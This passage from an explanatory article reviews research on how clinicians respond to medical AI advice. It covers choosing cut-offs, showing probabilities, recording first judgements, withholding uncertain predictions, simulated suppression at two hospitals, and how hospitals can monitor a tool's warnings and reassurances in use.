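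A cautious tool can also suit its users better. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 58 volunteers to judge from videos whether blood vessels in mouse brains were flowing or stalled. A simulated assistant came in three versions, each right 75% of the time. One rarely missed a stall, another rarely raised a false alarm, and the third made both errors equally often.

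Volunteers of average ability improved from 70% to 80% accuracy with the version that rarely missed stalls. With each of the other versions, they improved by only about four points, which was not statistically significant. Without help, they recognised 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones, so an assistant that caught stalls helped where they were weakest. They also seem to have found its false alarms easy to reject.

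Only eight of the middling volunteers used that version, and across all 58 volunteers the choice of version made no significant difference. Half of the vessels were stalled, a far higher rate than for most diseases. If errors were independent, about half of the warnings that contradicted a volunteer's judgement would therefore have been correct, compared with one in 20 for tool A. The volunteers had also practised with the assistant on 40 videos and learned the correct answer after each.

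The cut-off should therefore depend on the users' errors and the prevalence of the disease as well as the cost ratio. One way to choose it is to repeat the two-tool calculation for each candidate cut-off, using switch rates from a pilot. The pilot should test more than one setting, because clinicians may respond differently to a tool that gives more warnings. Letting each clinician adjust the cut-off is harder because, as Tomiyama and colleagues point out, regulators expect developers to validate a medical device's performance under controlled conditions.

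### Showing a probability instead of a verdict

If a tool reports a probability rather than only a verdict, the clinician can tell strong warnings from weak ones. A warning from tool A multiplies the odds of disease by 4.75 on average. But a score above tool B's higher cut-off should multiply them by about 10.6, while a score between B's two cut-offs should slightly reduce them.

The clinician still has to compare the probability with a treatment threshold, and few of the GPs in Kostopoulou and colleagues' 2022 study mentioned the official one. Showing the threshold beside the estimate would help, as long as the display also shows the cost ratio behind the threshold. Even then, clinicians may give the estimate too little weight, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did.

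In the experiment in *Beyond Predictions* (2025), explaining the AI's confidence alongside its decision raised the odds that people followed its advice by about 36%, the largest overall increase. When the advice was correct, however, a self-assessment by the AI increased compliance more. Neither result separates warnings from reassurances.

Image-based explanations of AI advice have had mixed results. In a study by Pesapane and colleagues, heatmaps roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice. But *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians, whose diagnoses were 11.3 percentage points less accurate when they saw predictions from a biased AI. Adding explanations of this kind did not make the loss significantly smaller.

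### Recording a first judgement

A tool can withhold its advice until the clinician has entered a decision or an estimate of the risk. In image reading, the clinician then has to search the whole image before seeing the tool's marks, so the absence of a mark can't end the search early. Recording this first judgment also gives the hospital the data it needs to calculate switch rates. Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had first read the scan without AI.

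The evidence that entering a judgement first prevents errors is weaker, since doing so did little to protect the radiologists in Pesapane and colleagues' study. It also takes time, and clinicians who know that a second opinion is coming may put less effort into their own.

A busy service could compromise by requiring a first judgement in a random sample of cases. That would be enough to monitor the tool, but it would protect only the patients in the sample.

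### Withholding uncertain predictions

A developer could use both cut-offs, A and B, in one tool. The tool would warn above B's cut-off, reassure below A's and give no advice in between. If the clinician in the example kept their first judgement whenever the tool gave no advice, they would make 4.9 misses and raise 124 false alarms. At a cost ratio of 9, the total harm would be 168 units, less than with either A or B alone. But if the clinician took the lack of advice as reassurance, and acted on it as often as on explicit reassurance, the result would be the same as with tool B.

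Designers can also base the choice to withhold advice on how the person receiving it responds. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) models a user who either accepts a recommendation or solves the case alone, so the AI's accuracy matters only when the user accepts the recommendation. Wolczynski (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, developed an algorithm that uses a person's habits of accepting and rejecting advice to decide when to advise them. Such a system could withhold the weak warnings that the clinician in the example accepts too easily. It would need records of the clinician's past responses, and could make mistakes if the clinician's habits changed.

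Researchers who simulate selective prediction, the practice of hiding unreliable predictions, usually assume that when a prediction is hidden, clinicians decide as if the AI did not exist. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians from nine American states. About three-quarters were physicians, and most of the others were physician assistants or nurse practitioners.

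The clinicians read about real patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or a combination. For each patient, they rated how likely each condition was and chose whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids. Each clinician saw nine of 45 cases, the first three without AI and the other six with it.

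The AI was a real model that made 135 predictions, one for each condition in each patient. The researchers picked out 28 predictions, nearly all of them wrong. They randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of those 28. Clinicians in the second group first had to confirm they understood that the message contained no prediction about the patient.

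The August 2025 version of the paper reports an accuracy of 66% for clinicians alone, 56% with the wrong predictions and 64% when the AI abstained. A later analysis of treatment decisions found a smaller recovery:

| Treatment decisions on the 28 predictions | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 55% | 41% |
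| False negative rate | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Abstaining removed almost all the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. For a patient who has a condition, a wrong prediction is a false negative. Clinicians missed as many treatments when this prediction was hidden as when it was shown, so they seem to have treated the lack of a prediction much like a prediction that the condition was absent. The extra misses were not offset by a lower false positive rate than without AI.

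Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have misunderstood the message despite the check, or focused on the conditions for which they could see a prediction. The false negative rate was 13 percentage points higher with abstention than without AI among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work, but only two points higher among those who had. But this comparison was exploratory, and the experienced users were also more likely to be older, male and physicians.

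On the other 107 predictions, which were mostly right, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% when clinicians saw every prediction and 83% with selective prediction. Weighting the two sets by size gives rough overall accuracies of 73%, 75% and 77%, so these results don't show that selective prediction is worse than having no AI. But these figures count misses and false alarms equally, and the researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, whereas a real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong. The clinicians were also answering an online survey, and the cases without AI always came first.

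### Simulated suppression at two hospitals

Brown and colleagues tested a system that must make such guesses, but with simulated clinicians. They used records of about 60,000 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and more than 360,000 at a Boston hospital. The two tasks were to identify emergency patients who would die or need intensive care within a day and to predict which patients would return to the emergency department within 30 days. A second model, called an auditor, hid predictions that it rated as likely to be wrong or highly uncertain.

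The researchers took the clinicians' first decisions from the records and used rules to simulate their responses to the tool's predictions. A simulated clinician always accepted a more severe prediction for patients who were elderly, took several medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint. For other patients, the clinician accepted 20% of such predictions. The clinician never accepted a less severe prediction.

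The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the bad outcome gets a higher risk rating than one who does not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. With a realistic AI, the results were:

| Task and hospital | AI alone | Clinicians alone | All predictions shown | Best of three auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
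| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

Hiding predictions reduced the AI's benefit where the AI was better than the clinicians. Where the clinicians were better, hiding predictions prevented most or all of the damage, though the Boston clinicians would still have done slightly better with no AI.

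Brown and colleagues assumed that clinicians accept only more severe predictions. They justified this partly by citing doctors' legal worries. They also wanted to avoid penalising good triage, since prompt treatment may have prevented the outcome that staff correctly feared. They varied the 20% acceptance rate and found similar results, but did not test what happens if clinicians also accept less severe predictions.

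Under that rule, showing a prediction can only move a patient towards urgent care or admission, so reassurances neither prevent unnecessary admissions nor send sick patients home. All the benefit of hiding predictions therefore comes from blocking false warnings. In the two-tool example, a clinician who accepted 65% of tool B's warnings and none of its reassurances would cause 180 units of harm, only slightly less than the 185 without a tool. Accepting 65% of both would reduce the harm to 158. If real clinicians accept some reassurances, showing every prediction could be more useful than the simulation implies, but so could hiding some, because that would also block false reassurances. It is therefore unclear whether the simulation overstates or understates the benefit of hiding predictions.

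The simulation also assumes that hiding a prediction leaves the clinician's decision unchanged. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment makes that doubtful, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider how users would interpret a missing prediction.

### Monitoring a tool in use

Hospitals can check for both problems by logging the clinician's first judgement, the tool's advice, the final decision and whether the patient turned out to have the disease. They should calculate switch rates separately for warnings and reassurances, then compare the disease rate in each group of disagreements with the treatment threshold:

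| First judgement | Tool's advice | Final decision | Expected disease rate | Likely problem if the rate is on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't treat | Treat | Treat | Above threshold | Excess caution |
| Don't treat | Treat | Don't treat | Below threshold | Clinicians reject too many warnings |
| Treat | Don't treat | Don't treat | Below threshold | False reassurance |
| Treat | Don't treat | Treat | Above threshold | Excess caution |

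With tool A and a threshold of 10%, the log would show excess caution in two groups of patients. Only 5.3% of those the clinician treated because of a warning would have the disease, and only 2.6% of those treated despite a reassurance.

Finding out what happened to untreated patients takes more work, because they may never have a definitive test. Hospitals can look for later diagnoses, return visits and deaths over the same follow-up period for every group, and can offer testing to a random sample. Collecting enough cases will also take time. With tool A, the clinician abandons treatment after a reassurance for only about 16 of every 1,000 patients, so a hospital would need more than 6,000 patients to collect 100 such cases.

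Referral volume gives an earlier signal. In the example, the clinician alone would refer or treat 135 patients. Tool A would raise that number to 237 and find about six more sick patients, or one for every 18 extra referrals. A hospital should also record how often the tool gives warnings, separately for each imaging machine. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, the same cut-off flagged 5.0% of mammograms from one manufacturer's devices and 23.5% from another's. If referrals rise after a hospital buys new scanners, the tool may be giving more warnings while clinicians respond to them as they did before.

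Disagreements won't reveal every false reassurance. If a radiologist sees the tool's output from the start and stops searching because nothing is marked, there is no first judgement to log. To detect this, a hospital could hide the output in a random sample of cases until the radiologist has finished reading, then show it so that the patient still benefits. If radiologists find a larger share of the unmarked tumours when the output is hidden, seeing no marks is causing them to miss some.

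Excess caution would show up as more referrals, frequent switches towards treatment and a disease rate below the threshold among the extra patients. False reassurance would show up as missed cases clustered among patients the tool had cleared or left unmarked, and referrals might stay level or fall. A clinic can have both problems at once, so total referrals may hardly change.
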